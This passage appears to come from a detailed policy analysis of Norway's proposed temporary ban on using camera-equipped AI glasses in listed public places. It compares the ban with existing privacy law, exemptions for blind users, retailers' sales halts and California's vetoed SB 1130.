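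He may also have committed a crime under section 267, which covers social media, depending on what the post reveals. Norway's Supreme Court (Høgsterett, 2019) heard the appeal of a parent whom lower courts had convicted for posting pictures of a daughter and information about her. A clip of a stranger lying on a towel contains less private information, so a conviction would be far from certain. A conviction would be more likely if he added her name and phone number or mocked her body in the caption.

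Section 267a would apply if the clip were offensive or obviously private. The statute's examples include intimate body parts, sexual life, violence and people in a very vulnerable situation. A clip of a sunbather in a swimsuit probably doesn't qualify, but one of her changing under a towel may well. Unlike the other rules, this one doesn't require publication, so sending the clip to a single friend is enough.

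Suppose he sends the ordinary swimsuit clip to four friends in a private chat. He has hardly shown it publicly, so sections 104 and 267 are difficult to apply, and the clip isn't private enough for section 267a. *Personvern og samtykke*, from the southern Norwegian municipality of Arendal, advises people to get consent before sharing portraits, even in closed groups. That is sensible advice, but the woman could have trouble enforcing it.

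Police can fine people under section 104 as well as under the Penal Code. The woman can also sue, and Carter-Ruck's *Norway Media Law Guide* describes claims for financial loss and distress. Instagram may remove the clip under its own rules before any authority opens a case.

Sæbø called the road to illegal sharing "incredibly short". Live streaming removes the steps between filming and posting, so a wearer starts both the legal recording and the illegal publication with the same command.

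### Is existing law enough?

Tung's case against a new ban was stronger than her remark about banning things people don't like. Norwegian law already punishes the most harmful acts, some of them with years in prison, and the man who posts the sunbather's clip is already breaking the law. Because the rules cover conduct rather than products, they will also apply to future devices, such as earbuds with cameras, without an amendment. They don't affect the many wearers who listen to podcasts or film their own children, whereas a new ban would apply to some of them.

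In July, Line Coll of the Data Protection Authority called this argument passive and reactive in an interview with the legal magazine Juristen, which Teknisk Ukeblad summarised. She agreed that current rules apply to the glasses, but said the country can also ban things when its rules prove inadequate. She said Norway does a great deal to limit harm in other areas but had not discussed doing so for smart glasses. She wanted a debate and a good, quick study, and said the authorities could consider stopping sales until the study was done, if they had the legal power.

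Coll fairly criticized Tung's logic, since a law can apply to a device and still not work. But her interview supports the study better than the pause. The gap she named, the missing rules on uses such as face recognition, has little to do with an ordinary clip of a sunbather, and a halt to sales would not have affected the glasses Norwegians already owned. She was also careful about the legal basis, and her agency had not examined whether EEA rules would allow a ban.

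Norway has had a similar debate before. In June 2018, the justice ministry published a paper on offensive images, which listed six sections of the Penal Code and section 104 of the Copyright Act that already covered parts of the problem. Although these rules still applied, the government decided they were not enough and proposed a new provision, section 267a, which took effect on 1 July 2021. The reform took three years from paper to law, which helps to explain why Micaelsen wants a temporary measure in the meantime. It also shows an alternative to his plan, since it banned a specific act without restricting cameras.

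In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had failed to protect the private life of a girl whose stepfather hid a camera in a bathroom to film her when she was 14. A Swedish appeal court had acquitted him of sexual molestation, partly because he had not meant her to find out, and Sweden had no general rule against filming someone without consent. By the time of the 2013 judgment, Sweden had made secret filming in homes, toilets and changing rooms a crime. The judgment does not require Norway to forbid filming on beaches, but it shows that a state can have several rules that look relevant and still leave a victim without protection, especially when those rules are based on the assumption that the victim will notice what is happening.

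### Missing rules and missing detection

Critics of existing law often conflate the complaint that some harmful acts are legal with the complaint that illegal acts go undiscovered. These problems need different remedies, and the beach example involves both problems.

This problem is a gap in the rules, and even perfect detection of filming would not fix it. If the sunbather's phone alerted her whenever a camera filmed her, she could confront the man or move. But if he kept the clip to himself, neither the police nor the Data Protection Authority could do much for her.

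Suppose instead that the Storting made it a crime to film anyone on a beach without consent, but people noticed the glasses no more often than they do today. The woman would have a new right but would almost never know when she could use it. Silvia Masiero, another professor at the University of Oslo, told Digi.no that she had tested the glasses and found it hard to know whether they were filming her. Her colleague Fahd Newaz, who owns two pairs, said most people notice nothing when he wears them. These are only two people's impressions, but both paid far more attention to the glasses than a sunbather would.

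In the example, the problem with filming an adult and keeping an ordinary clip is mostly a gap in the rules, which poor detection makes worse. Posting the clip breaks at least one law and perhaps three, so the problem there is almost entirely detection. The woman will find out only if she comes across the video or hears about it from someone who recognises her. Detection is also the problem with the picture the man sent to the assistant. The people in it have no reason to ask Meta what it holds, although they have a right to ask and Meta has duties towards them.

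Tung's claim was therefore right about publication but weak about recording. Her change of mind in August suggests she came to see part of this.

A ban on using AI glasses in selected places would address both gaps indirectly. It would prohibit something that is now legal, and it would let a lifeguard who recognises the glasses act without knowing whether they are recording. A ban on secret filming would target the wrongdoing more directly, but the lifeguard would still have to detect the recording.

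### What the digital services law would add

According to Teknisk Ukeblad, Norway is also preparing a digital services law, due in 2027, that would give technology companies more responsibility. It would bring the EU's Digital Services Act into Norwegian law. The Act covers online services such as Instagram and has no rules on cameras or the people who wear them.

The new law would mainly help the sunbather after the man posts the clip. She can already report it through Instagram, but the law would require platforms to make reporting illegal content easy, decide on her report without undue delay and tell her the decision. National law determines what is illegal, so a clip that breaches section 104 would count as illegal content. If Instagram refused to remove the video, she could complain to the company and then take the dispute to an independent body.

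All of this still requires her to find the clip, but another part of the Act applies even if she never does. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, including Instagram and Facebook, must assess at least once a year how their services contribute to risks such as privacy violations and gender-based violence, and must reduce those risks. A regulator could ask what Instagram does about accounts that specialise in secret footage of women, even if none of the women has complained. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

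That duty could reduce the audience for pick-up videos and so weaken one motive for making them. It would not reach clips that men keep on their phones or exchange in private chats, where the woman is least likely to find out.

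## Where the ban would apply and who would be exempt

The laws that already protect the sunbather at Huk depend mostly on what the man does with his clip. The proposed ban would depend on where he is when he wears the glasses. The government has given examples under each of its three grounds for choosing places, and the reports by Digi.no, ABC News and Reuters together produce this list:

- places where the public gathers: parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, amusement parks and public events such as concerts and sports matches
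- places for children: schools, nurseries, playgrounds, youth clubs and events for children
- places where privacy matters most: health institutions, doctors' offices, swimming pools, and gyms with changing rooms and showers

The ministry is also considering extending the ban to universities, university colleges and other places of education. It has said only that the ban could apply to the listed places, so the bill may drop some or add others.

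Gyms are an example of how much the ban's wording will matter. The government mentions gyms that have changing rooms and showers, which suggests that the ban would cover the whole gym, including the exercise areas. A yoga studio without changing rooms or showers would then be exempt. But the pick-up videos from the Sydney study include women filmed at the gym, and women in a yoga class have much the same reason to object to being filmed. The ban could cover only the changing rooms if the aim is to protect people while they change, but if the aim is to protect people while they exercise, it shouldn't depend on whether the building has showers.

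California's legislature passed a bill covering a much shorter list of places. It would have penalised people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in changing rooms, doctors' offices and other spaces that people generally consider private. The governor vetoed it about a week before Norway's announcement, ABC News reported. The bill roughly matched the privacy ground in Norway's proposal but left out parks, beaches and museums, where the Norwegian ban would affect far more people.

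### The edges of the list

The first ground is the hardest to limit. Digi.no quotes the government's phrase as *der allmennheten ferdes*, roughly "where the general public moves about". *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* refers to places where the public regularly "gather", which sounds narrower because it would cover a beach but might not cover a pavement. The Norwegian phrase fits a shopping street better than a museum, yet no street appears among the examples.

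Leaving out ordinary streets is probably deliberate, since a ban that included them would come close to the total ban that the government has ruled out. But events can temporarily change how a street is used. On 17 May, Norway's national day, thousands of schoolchildren parade through central Oslo while their families film them. The parade is plainly an event for children. If the ban covered it, wearing AI glasses on Karl Johans gate would be illegal for a few hours a year, though parents could still film with their phones.

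The list also leaves out buses, which is harder to defend. A passenger may sit for half an hour opposite a stranger who is close enough to film her face clearly and record her phone call. She can't easily leave before her stop, whereas someone in a park can walk away. A list based on the risk to bystanders would include buses before most parks. Public transport companies could make their own rules, but under a national law passengers wouldn't have to check the rules again when they change from a bus to a train.

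Whether the ban covers a restaurant would depend on its location. A café inside a shopping centre seems to be covered, while a branch of the same chain across the road is not. Guests at both sit for an hour or two and talk about private matters. One reason to leave restaurants out of a national ban is that owners can ask wearers to take off their glasses, but that reason also applies to shopping centres.

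Most offices aren't open to the public, so they fall outside the list as well. Colleagues spend far more time near each other than strangers on a beach do, but their employer can set rules. Offices with visitors are hard to classify. The government has named doctors' receptions but not welfare offices, where a person applying for disability benefit may reveal as much about her health as a patient does at a doctor's reception.

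A ban on wearing AI glasses in parks would also affect people who are only passing through. Someone who cycles to work through a park in prescription AI glasses, with the camera idle, would have to change glasses at each end of the park or take a longer route. A ban only on recording would let them keep the glasses on. The law could also exempt people who are passing through, but it would then have to define whether someone who stops briefly, for example to drink some water, still qualifies.

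The boundaries of a beach are also unclear. Norwegians have a legal right to walk and swim along much of the coast, and many swim from bare rocks that people wouldn't call a beach in winter. A law could avoid disputes by covering only bathing places and parks that a municipality has marked with a sign. Norway's Alcohol Act instead forbids drinking on streets, squares and roads, in parks and in other public places, without listing them by name. That wording leaves few gaps, but a similar rule for glasses would also cover streets and bus stops. Limiting a temporary ban to signed places is the better choice, because wearers need to know where to take the glasses off.

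### What "private use" means inside a listed place

The government has promised that private use will stay legal, along with use where nobody else risks being filmed without consent. These exemptions are much harder to interpret at a swimming pool than in someone's living room.

"Private" probably refers to places, such as homes, gardens and cars. It could instead describe the purpose, as it does in the GDPR's household exemption, but then the ban would forbid very little. Nearly everyone who films at the beach does so for personal reasons, including the man at Huk before he posts his clip.

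Listed places can also be temporarily private. A family might hire a municipal pool for a birthday party, with only their guests and a lifeguard present. If the lifeguard and the guests' parents agree to filming, the promise about consent should protect a father who records the party through his glasses. A law that depends on who is in view protects people well in principle, but a wearer can break it without noticing. For example, a swimmer filming alone on a beach puts nobody at risk, but his filming would become illegal as soon as another swimmer came into view, even if he hadn't seen her.

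The elite sports school in Lillehammer is the most realistic example so far. Its biathlon coach, Aasmund Kjøllmoen Steien, wears the glasses to record training sessions so that the skiers can later study their technique and tactics from his point of view. Mosajeva and Bækkelien report that the school used to film with phones, which he found awkward. With the glasses, he can concentrate on giving feedback. The pupils know about the camera, and one said that being filmed with the glasses was not very different from being filmed with a phone.

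The pupils' consent may be less free than it looks. The Data Protection Authority told NRK that children and young people can find it hard to refuse, and a young biathlete who wants her coach to pick her for a race has a reason to say yes. The pupils NRK interviewed said they liked the glasses, and they may well mean it, but they were speaking publicly about a tool that their coach favours and a sponsor supplies. The recordings also happen on the shooting range and the course, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a rule for schools applies only in the school building or also covers pupils when they train elsewhere.

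### Schools and municipalities that have already acted

Many Norwegians already face bans on AI glasses without a new law. In August, the education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, asked municipalities and schools on Facebook to ban the glasses. According to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026), she wrote that pupils should not have to wonder whether someone was filming them, recording what they said or sharing the recordings.

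She also linked the appeal to the government's cautious approach to AI in schools. Pupils in the first seven years are mostly not supposed to have access to generative AI, because they must first learn to read, write, do arithmetic and think for themselves. This reason for a ban is separate from privacy and would apply equally to glasses with no camera, which could still read out answers during a test. A school can ban the glasses on both grounds, while the national proposal rests on privacy.

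Nordtun asked for the ban to go into the schools' rules of conduct, which apply to pupils but not adults. Fredrikstad partly closed this gap by extending its ban to everyone who works with children. Digi.no quoted Fredrikstad's director of childhood services, Marianne Bekker, describing the wider ban. She mentioned employees and children, but not parents who wear the glasses when they collect a child from nursery.

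Lillehammer has ruled out AI glasses in all municipal services for now, including its schools. The rule doesn't cover the sports school, which is private, so Steien was still using his pair in October. A national law would end this difference between schools in the same town.

On 16 September the teachers' union, Utdanningsforbundet, asked the government for a national temporary ban wherever there are children. Its leader, Geir Røsvoll, said the technology made both teachers and pupils feel unsafe in the classroom. Kommunal Rapport's *Utdanningsforbundet vil ha raskt forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) reports that the Red Party, the Greens, SV, the Centre Party, the Conservatives and the Christian Democrats were open to changing the law for schools and nurseries. Together with Labour, these six hold 119 of the Storting's 169 seats. This part of the ban has much broader support than the part about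 parks and beaches, although being open to a change does not commit a party to vote for a particular bill. Mathilde Tybring-Gjedde of the Conservatives said it mattered little whether the ban came through a law, school rules or both, as long as it came fast.

### The Centre Party's demand

The Centre Party has called for a ban on all use of the glasses where there are children, not only in schools, Digi.no reported. Bent-Joacim Bentzen wanted the ban immediately. He proposed following Fredrikstad's local example with a temporary national ban until the government had settled the matter.

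Taken literally, the demand would apply wherever a child is present, which is almost everywhere, including buses, restaurants, streets such as Karl Johans gate, and private homes. A mother who filmed her own baby through her glasses would break the rule. In a shop, the ban would start when a child came in and end when the child left. Wearers would also have to guess ages, because a 17-year-old who looks like an adult is still legally a child in Norway.

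Bentzen's example, a live-streamed nappy change at nursery, supports a much narrower rule. Adults know that nurseries, schools, playgrounds and youth clubs are for children, so a ban in these places would cover the case he described without requiring anyone to check whether there are children in a supermarket. The government's list already includes these places, so the Centre Party may get most of what it wants without changing the bill.

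### Museums, employers and universities

The Norwegian Museum of Science and Technology in Oslo banned the use of smart glasses indoors in September. Its director, Frode Meinich, told the newspaper Aftenposten that visitors should feel confident that nobody was filming them. *Teknisk museum forbyr smartbriller* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the museum still allows ordinary photography and filming for private use unless it has stated otherwise. Visitors may therefore film with a phone but not with glasses. The museum's reason is that people notice a phone more easily.

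The museum also made an exception for people who use the glasses because of a disability. They may wear them but may not photograph or film visitors or staff. This is probably the most useful model so far, but it is stricter than it sounds because the glasses take a picture when the wearer asks about something in view, as the Vigeland Park example showed. If a blind visitor asks what is in a display case and a guard is standing next to it, the glasses photograph the guard. The exception works only if the museum interprets its rule as a ban on deliberately recording people.

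Among employers, DNB is concerned about customer information, and Equinor about security and the working environment. *Her er det forbudt med KI-briller på jobb* (Ramussen, 2026) reports that union representatives in one Oslo district secured a ban on using smart glasses at work because they wanted employees to feel safe there. That ban protects employees from being recorded by colleagues, and possibly by managers. A national ban covering only listed places such as parks and museums would not protect an employee whose manager wears smart glasses to meetings.

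NTNU's draft has the most detailed sanctions. Its proposed discipline for employees would apply while they work for the university, which seems to include work away from campus, such as a lecturer attending a conference in Berlin. Students who use the glasses or make hidden recordings would face exclusion from campus. According to Digi.no, the director, Bjørn Haugstad, said that people should be able to move around the campus without worrying about being recorded with technology they can barely see.

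Exclusion is a harsh penalty for a student who looked up a word through her glasses in the canteen, and the draft would be easier to defend if it reserved exclusion for secret recording. Other institutions had not gone as far by late November. The University of Agder may cover the glasses in guidelines on recording and streaming lectures, and the University of Bergen had not reached a conclusion.

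Universities are a difficult case for the national list because most of their students are adults and much of the campus is open to anyone. The best reason to include them is to protect classroom debate. Murray, a law professor quoted in Times Higher Education's *Will smart glasses make it too risky to speak up in class?*, fears that people will take fewer intellectual risks if their remarks in a debate can be shared out of context. His example is a discussion of the legal framework in war, where a student might have to try out a view she doesn't hold. A phone recording could do the same damage, and nobody has shown that the glasses have made students quieter. But this concern would justify a ban in seminar rooms more than one in open areas such as the car park.

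The Australian article *Smart Glasses Expose Blind Spot In University Policy*, from Future Campus, calls a blanket campus ban poor policy because it could harm disabled people who use the glasses as an aid. Unless NTNU's final rules include an exception for disabled users, a blind student there would be worse off than a blind visitor to the science museum.

### What a house rule can do, and what needs a law

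The owner of a building can act faster than Norway's government, which will have taken more than half a year to get from its announcement to a bill. The owner also needs no proof that anyone has recorded anything. TivoliVredenburg, a concert hall in Utrecht in the Netherlands, banned camera glasses in its house rules after a man was caught filming women in the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam. Within weeks, a security guard turned away a visitor who refused to take his glasses off, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Camera glasses no longer welcome at music venue in Utrecht* (2025).

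House rules can also be more precise than a statute. A museum can lend visitors an audio guide in exchange for their glasses, and a gym can forbid phones and glasses in the changing room while allowing both elsewhere. An employer can extend its rule to earbuds and apply it to staff wherever they work. If a rule works badly, the owner can change it the next day.

A property owner's ban on AI glasses applies only on the property and is usually enforced by asking people to leave, so it does little on an open beach. The owner also has to want a ban. A shopping centre has little reason to ban AI glasses if one of its tenants is an optician who sells them, lets customers try them on, and uses the income to help pay the rent. A national ban would apply to the centre anyway, and lawmakers would have to decide whether customers may test the camera in the shop.

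A law can also require exemptions. Today a blind person has to find out what each museum, bank and university allows. Norwegian discrimination law gives disabled people some protection against rules that exclude them without good reason, but asserting that right at a ticket desk is unpleasant. A national exemption would spare blind people from having to do this, provided that it also applied to owners' own stricter rules. If it applied only to the statutory ban, NTNU could keep a total ban that included blind students.

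Erlend Andreas Methi, legal director at the Data Protection Authority, told Aftenposten that the privacy problems were too great to leave to individual organisations and that national measures were urgent. He is right about beaches and public parks, where house rules hardly work. The case for national measures is weaker in museums and offices, because owners have already shown that they can act.

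### What blind people use the glasses for

The ministry has promised exemptions for vulnerable groups and, in limited cases, for socially useful purposes, according to the statement that Digi.no quotes. The English version in ABC News combines the two, as if only vulnerable groups could have useful purposes. Journalists, coaches and researchers could qualify under the Norwegian wording, but probably not under the English one.

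Blind people are the clearest candidates for an exemption. *«Pervobriller» hjelper blinde Siri å se* (Trong-Johansen, 2026) describes how Siri Rudlende, who was born blind, asks her glasses what she is holding, what a sign says and whether a sweater belongs in the light or the dark wash. Arnt Beckstrøm Holte, also blind from birth, uses his to tell a carton of lactose-free milk from one of elderflower juice. He called a ban a big step backwards, according to *Blinde Arnt benytter KI-briller til hverdags* (Nag, 2026).

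Holte said this in early July, when SV was demanding a ban on the glasses themselves. Under the government's proposal, he could still use them in his kitchen, and Rudlende could still use them for laundry. Blind users could lose help outside the home, such as reading a price in a shopping centre, a label in a museum or the name on a clinic door. They are also less likely to know the layout of these places, so the loss could be serious even though the best-known examples come from private life.

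Evidence from larger groups supports the same conclusion, though most of it concerns phones. In 2018 Danna Gurari and colleagues published VizWiz, a collection of more than 31,000 spoken questions that blind people had asked about photos they took with their phones. Many of the questions were about what an object was or what some text said. More than a quarter could not be answered from the photo, often because it was blurred or missed the object. A camera in a pair of glasses might reduce that problem because it points where the head points. It also leaves both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. Future Campus describes more specialised work in Australia, where University of Technology Sydney researchers are combining glasses with spatial audio to help people identify objects, and a Monash University project aims to help people whose brains have trouble processing what they see.

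The Norwegian Association of the Blind has pressed for an exemption, Teknisk Ukeblad reported, and few people in the debate seem to oppose one. In *Karianne Tung ser verden gjennom rosenrøde Meta-briller*, Nilsen (2026) argued that Norway could ban the glasses and still let blind people use them. Rudlende's story had made her regret wanting to call them "perv glasses" in a headline. The disagreement will be about how far the exemption goes and who else gets it.

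People with partial sight, hearing loss or memory problems also have good claims to an exemption. Glasses that caption speech could help a deaf woman follow a museum tour, and someone with a brain injury may need reminders of where he is. People who wear AI glasses with ordinary prescription lenses have a weaker claim, because they need the lenses but not the camera and could buy a second pair without one. Exempting everyone who needs glasses to see would exempt a large share of adults.

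Proving a disability is also awkward. A white cane is visible, but many people with partial sight don't carry one. Norwegian municipalities already issue a companion card to some disabled people who need help at events, and a similar card could work here. SV's idea of exempting glasses that count as assistive devices is harder to apply, because Rudlende and a pick-up artist may own the same model. The exemption therefore has to depend on who is wearing the glasses.

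### By person, by purpose or by mode

An exemption can apply to a group of people, to a reason for using the glasses, or to a setting on the device that makes recording impossible. Each would treat these three visitors differently:

| Case | Exemption by person | Exemption by purpose | Exemption by device mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind woman looking for her locker in a changing room | Allowed, even with undressed people in view | Allowed if reading signs and numbers is an approved purpose | Allowed only if the glasses can read text without keeping or sending pictures |
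| A journalist at a concert | Allowed if she belongs to an approved group, such as holders of a press card | Allowed if the reporting serves the public interest | Allowed, but useless to her because she can't record |
| A tourist using translation in a museum | Not allowed | Allowed if translation is an approved purpose | Speech translation allowed with the camera blocked, signs not |

The changing room is the hardest case because both sides have a strong claim. A blind woman wants to find locker 114 without asking a stranger. The other people there are naked, and her glasses may send a picture of them to Meta's servers. She can't see who is in the frame, so she can't keep them out of it. She could also use Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers and works with Meta's glasses, but a volunteer would then see the room live.

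A good exemption would let her wear the glasses in the reception, the corridors and the café, but not where people undress. There, the pool would have to offer an alternative, such as raised numbers on the lockers, a private cubicle or an employee who can help. She would still lose some of the independence that users value in the glasses. That loss seems reasonable in one room, but it would not be across a whole museum. A mode that recognised text on the glasses themselves, and immediately deleted every picture, would remove most of the conflict if an outside body could confirm that it worked.

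A journalist reviewing a concert could film with an ordinary camera, which the ban wouldn't cover. She would need AI glasses only if she had to record secretly, for instance to show guards beating members of the audience. The Norwegian press's own ethical code allows hidden cameras only when there is no other way to uncover something of great importance to society. A law could use a similar test to decide when journalists are exempt.

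That test is based on purpose, so it would include a freelancer without a press card and exclude a news influencer who films homeless people for entertainment. But nobody at the entrance can judge a person's purpose, and the freelancer can't explain her investigation to the guards she is investigating. An exemption for journalism would therefore have to be a defence she could use if somebody reported her, and she would take a risk each time she relied on it.

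The tourist has the weakest case for an exemption. A phone can translate a sign, and few people would consider a museum visitor from Madrid a vulnerable person. An exemption for translation would also be easy to abuse, since anyone wearing the glasses could say they were reading a sign. To translate speech, though, the glasses need only their microphones. If the tourist covers the lens with an opaque sticker, other people can see that the camera is blocked, and he can still follow a guided tour in Norwegian. The museum would have to accept the microphones, which it might not do near an office or a first-aid room.

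None of the three methods works for all of the cases. A workable law would probably exempt disabled people in most listed places but not where people undress, give journalists a defence based on purpose, and let everyone else wear the glasses only with a visible cover over the lens. The biathlon coach would need separate permission and would have to show why a helmet camera wouldn't be enough. Without that test, which may seem strict, "socially useful" could include uses that are merely convenient.

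### Meta's response

At the November panel that Resvoll reported on, Meta's Alex Himel also hoped the proposal would take account of people who get great value from the glasses.

His category is much wider than the government's. A podcast listener can get great value from the glasses, and so can a man who films strangers for Instagram. If value to the wearer were enough for an exemption, the ban would cover hardly anyone who had paid several thousand kroner for a pair. Under the government's wording, exemptions depend on vulnerability and benefit to society, which at least gives some weight to the people in front of the camera.

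Himel's argument is much stronger for blind users, and Meta could make their exemption easier to grant. A physical shutter would let other people see that the camera was blocked, and a text-reading mode that sent nothing to Meta's servers would make the glasses less of a threat in a clinic. Both have drawbacks for Meta, since a shutter makes the camera more conspicuous and pictures that never leave the glasses can't be used to improve its AI. But they would give the Storting a reason to allow more.

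## A ban on use compared with other kinds of rule

The government wants to restrict where people use AI glasses. Politicians, consumer groups and regulators in Norway and abroad have tried other approaches, such as keeping the glasses out of shops, punishing certain recordings or making manufacturers change the product. Each approach applies to different people and takes effect at a different time, so each protects bystanders in only some situations.

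Suppose a man visits an art museum in Oslo wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses that he bought from an optician in the spring. He asks the assistant who painted a portrait, then films the room for half a minute, including a woman on a bench who doesn't notice she is being filmed. The museum allows photography and has no rule about glasses.

If the Storting passes the government's ban and museums stay on the list, the man breaks the law by using the glasses in the gallery. A guard who recognises the frame can tell him to stop before he films anybody. But the ban applies only to the wearer, so the optician can keep selling the glasses and Meta can keep making them as they are. The ban also doesn't stop the man from filming the woman with his phone, or with the glasses once she is at the tram stop outside.

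### SV's proposal and a ban on sale

In August the Socialist Left Party (SV) was drafting a proposal to forbid AI glasses, with some exceptions for glasses that qualify as assistive devices. Its representative Mirell Høyer-Berntsen called the glasses a "game changer" for privacy, Digi.no reported. The draft was a *representantforslag*, a proposal that members of the Storting can put forward without the government. Most such proposals ask the government to act and contain no finished legal text, so if SV's had passed, the ministry now preparing the ban on use would probably have drafted the law.

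It is unclear whether SV submitted the proposal. The government's announcement on 5 October may have made it less urgent, but the two sides still disagree because the government wants the glasses to remain legal.

The Digi.no report does not specify what SV meant by "forbid". A ban on owning the glasses would make an offender of everyone who already owns a pair, even if they kept it at home. A ban on sales is the more natural reading, since SV has also called for a halt to sales until rules are in place.

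SV's leader, Kirsti Bergstø, gave a good reason to regulate sales of AI glasses. According to Digi.no, she told the newspaper Klassekampen in June that these were "completely ordinary glasses that can be used in quite unusual ways". The glasses are hard to pick out when people wear them in public, but easy to find in a shop, because the optician has to tell customers what they are. An inspector can check the shelves without guards having to examine people's faces.

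A ban on selling AI glasses would not affect the man in the museum, who already owns his pair, or a French tourist who bought hers in Lyon. It would reduce the number of wearers only gradually, as old pairs broke and fewer new ones replaced them.

Its effect would therefore depend on when it started. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold 2 million pairs in 2023 and 2024 combined and more than 7 million in 2025, according to Digi.no, and forecasts for 2026 are 20 million. If the forecasts hold, 2026 will account for about two-thirds of all pairs sold since the start of 2023. Nobody has published the Norwegian figure, but if sales in Norway have grown at a similar rate, many of the people who want the glasses will already have them by the time a ban starts in the second half of 2027.

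A ban on sale would also prevent uses that hardly anyone objects to. The biathlon coach in Lillehammer couldn't replace a broken pair, and someone who wanted the glasses only to listen to podcasts at home couldn't buy a pair with a camera. The government's proposed ban doesn't cover use at home.

SV's exception for assistive devices would probably be easier to apply under a ban on sales than under a ban on use. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, already lends equipment to people with lasting impairments, and it could lend AI glasses in the same way. A blind woman would then prove her need once, when she got the glasses. Under a ban on use, she might have to explain it repeatedly to guards. But a ban on sales would be worse for people without a formal diagnosis. A man whose memory has begun to fail could not buy a pair at all, while the government's proposal would let him use them at home.

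Norwegians could also order the glasses from a foreign online shop unless the law covered imports. At the end of August, Holmes (2026), in *Concerns rise over legislative management of 'smart glasses' amid popularity spike*, reported for the Melbourne radio station 3AW that the Australian government was considering an import ban. Nigel Phair, a professor of cyber security at Monash University, told the station he did not think such a ban was feasible. A few days later, Thairath Online's *Norway Plans to Tighten Controls on Smart Glasses with Cameras* (2026) reported that the government had said its discussions did not include a ban on imports. The later report is probably the better guide because it relays the government's own clarification.

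A pause in sales, as Line Coll of the Data Protection Authority has suggested, would be a milder version of a ban on sale.

### The Consumer Council's appeal to opticians

The Consumer Council has tried to stop sales without a law. By early September, Finn Myrstad had called on shops to take the glasses off their shelves until their legal status was clear, according to Thairath Online. He repeated the request after the government announced its plan. Myrstad told NTB that the glasses pave the way for a surveillance society that very few people want, and said he was surprised that the chains chose to stock them.

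On the afternoon of 5 October, NTB asked the chains whether they would stop selling the glasses. Synsam, Brilleland and Interoptik, which all sell them, had not answered when Digi.no published the story the next morning. Specsavers replied that it did not sell smart glasses.

An afternoon is a short time for a company to decide whether to drop a product, so a chain's silence does not mean it has refused. But two of the three chains, Brilleland and Interoptik, have a strong reason to refuse. Both belong to EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses, so the Consumer Council was asking them to stop selling their owner's fastest-growing product. Synsam is not part of that group and could stop more easily, though its customers could then buy the glasses at Brilleland.

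In the appeal, Myrstad asked the shops to wait until it was clear whether the glasses were legal. If the Storting passes the ban as the government has described it, selling and owning them will be legal, and a chain that had paused sales could then start selling them again. That would be unlikely to satisfy the Consumer Council, which has previously asked for a total ban on such glasses.

### The Dutch chain that stopped

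A similar campaign in the Netherlands got further. On 2 October, three days before Norway's announcement, the eyewear chain Hans Anders said it had suspended sales of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops. CNA's *Dutch eyewear chain Hans Anders halts sale of Meta glasses* (2026), a Reuters story, called it one of the first such moves by a retailer. The Dutch online shop Wehkamp also paused sales.

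Hans Anders gave privacy concerns as its reason. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hans Anders pulls Meta’s Ray-Ban glasses from Dutch and Belgian stores*, a spokesperson pointed to the public and political debate and to questions about "the conditions under which this technology can be used". The company did not say that the glasses were illegal or that it would never sell them again. It will decide whether to resume sales once the debate has ended, but a debate of this kind has no clear end.

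The chain was under pressure. The newspaper AD had reported on strangers secretly filming people in public, especially women. Offlimits, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, said it was helping hundreds of women filmed without consent, many of whom had seen the images online (Quell, 2026, *Hans Anders to stop selling camera glasses over privacy concerns*). No one has produced nearly as many complaints in Norway, although the Dutch figure comes from a group campaigning on the issue. The Dutch data protection authority had also warned wearers that they generally may not share videos of identifiable people without permission, and it was considering further measures.

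Hans Anders probably found it easier to stop selling the glasses than Brilleland or Interoptik would. Its parent company, Nexeye, belongs to the private equity firm KKR, not the manufacturer. Nexeye runs 776 shops in five countries and had never sold the glasses in three of those countries (Germany, Austria and Sweden), so suspending one product in the other two may not have cost it much.

A company can voluntarily halt sales within days, and nobody has to define AI glasses in law or show that a ban is proportionate. But the halt binds only that company, which can end it without anyone's permission. If every optician in Oslo had followed Hans Anders in October, the man in the museum would still have had the glasses he bought in the spring, and his sister, who wants a pair like his, could have ordered them online.

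Dutch campaigners are looking to the courts as well as to shops. The consumer group Consumentenbond used a sticker in a test to get around Meta's safeguard for the recording light, and has since threatened to sue the company unless the glasses comply with privacy law. A successful lawsuit would bind Meta and could affect every pair on sale in the Netherlands, but it would take years, and the court would apply existing rules.

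### California's vetoed bill

Senate Bill 1130 in California would have punished people for what they recorded while allowing them to wear the glasses anywhere. Its sponsor was Eloise Gómez Reyes, a state senator, and Senator Reyes's office promoted it in February as a law that "holds all parties accountable". The legislature amended it nine times before passing it at the end of August. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) reproduces, had four main rules:

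- People could not use a wearable device to record someone in a part of a shop or office where that person could reasonably expect privacy, unless the person explicitly agreed.
- People could not disable a light or sound that shows a device is recording.
- From 1 January 2028, companies could not make or sell a wearable recording device in California unless it had a signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby.
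- Companies could not sell products meant mainly for disabling that signal, and people could not buy or use them.

Anyone who broke either of the first two rules would have faced a fine of up to $1,500, up to a year in jail, or both. A person or company that knowingly broke the other two would have faced a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Victims could not have sued under the new offence, so they would have needed a prosecutor to take up the case.

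The bill addressed several problems that Norway's ministry still has to solve. It defined "capture" as collecting sound or video of another person and then storing it or sending it to someone else. Temporary processing was excluded, so glasses that only amplified a friend's voice would have remained legal. A live stream would have counted as capture even if the wearer kept no file. The bill also exempted disabled people who use assistive technology in daily life. A blind woman using her glasses to find a locker in a changing room would probably have been exempt, even if other people were undressing in front of her.

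The bill would have done little for the woman on the museum bench, because the man could have filmed her without breaking it. It defined "place of business" as an office or a retail establishment where the public receives goods or services. That clearly covers the museum shop, but less clearly a gallery. Even if a court included the gallery, a visitor in a room full of strangers would have little legal expectation of privacy.

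If he had filmed people in the museum's toilets, they would clearly have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and lawyers would have argued over whether a museum counts as a shop. Norway's list avoids that argument by naming museums.

### Why the governor vetoed it

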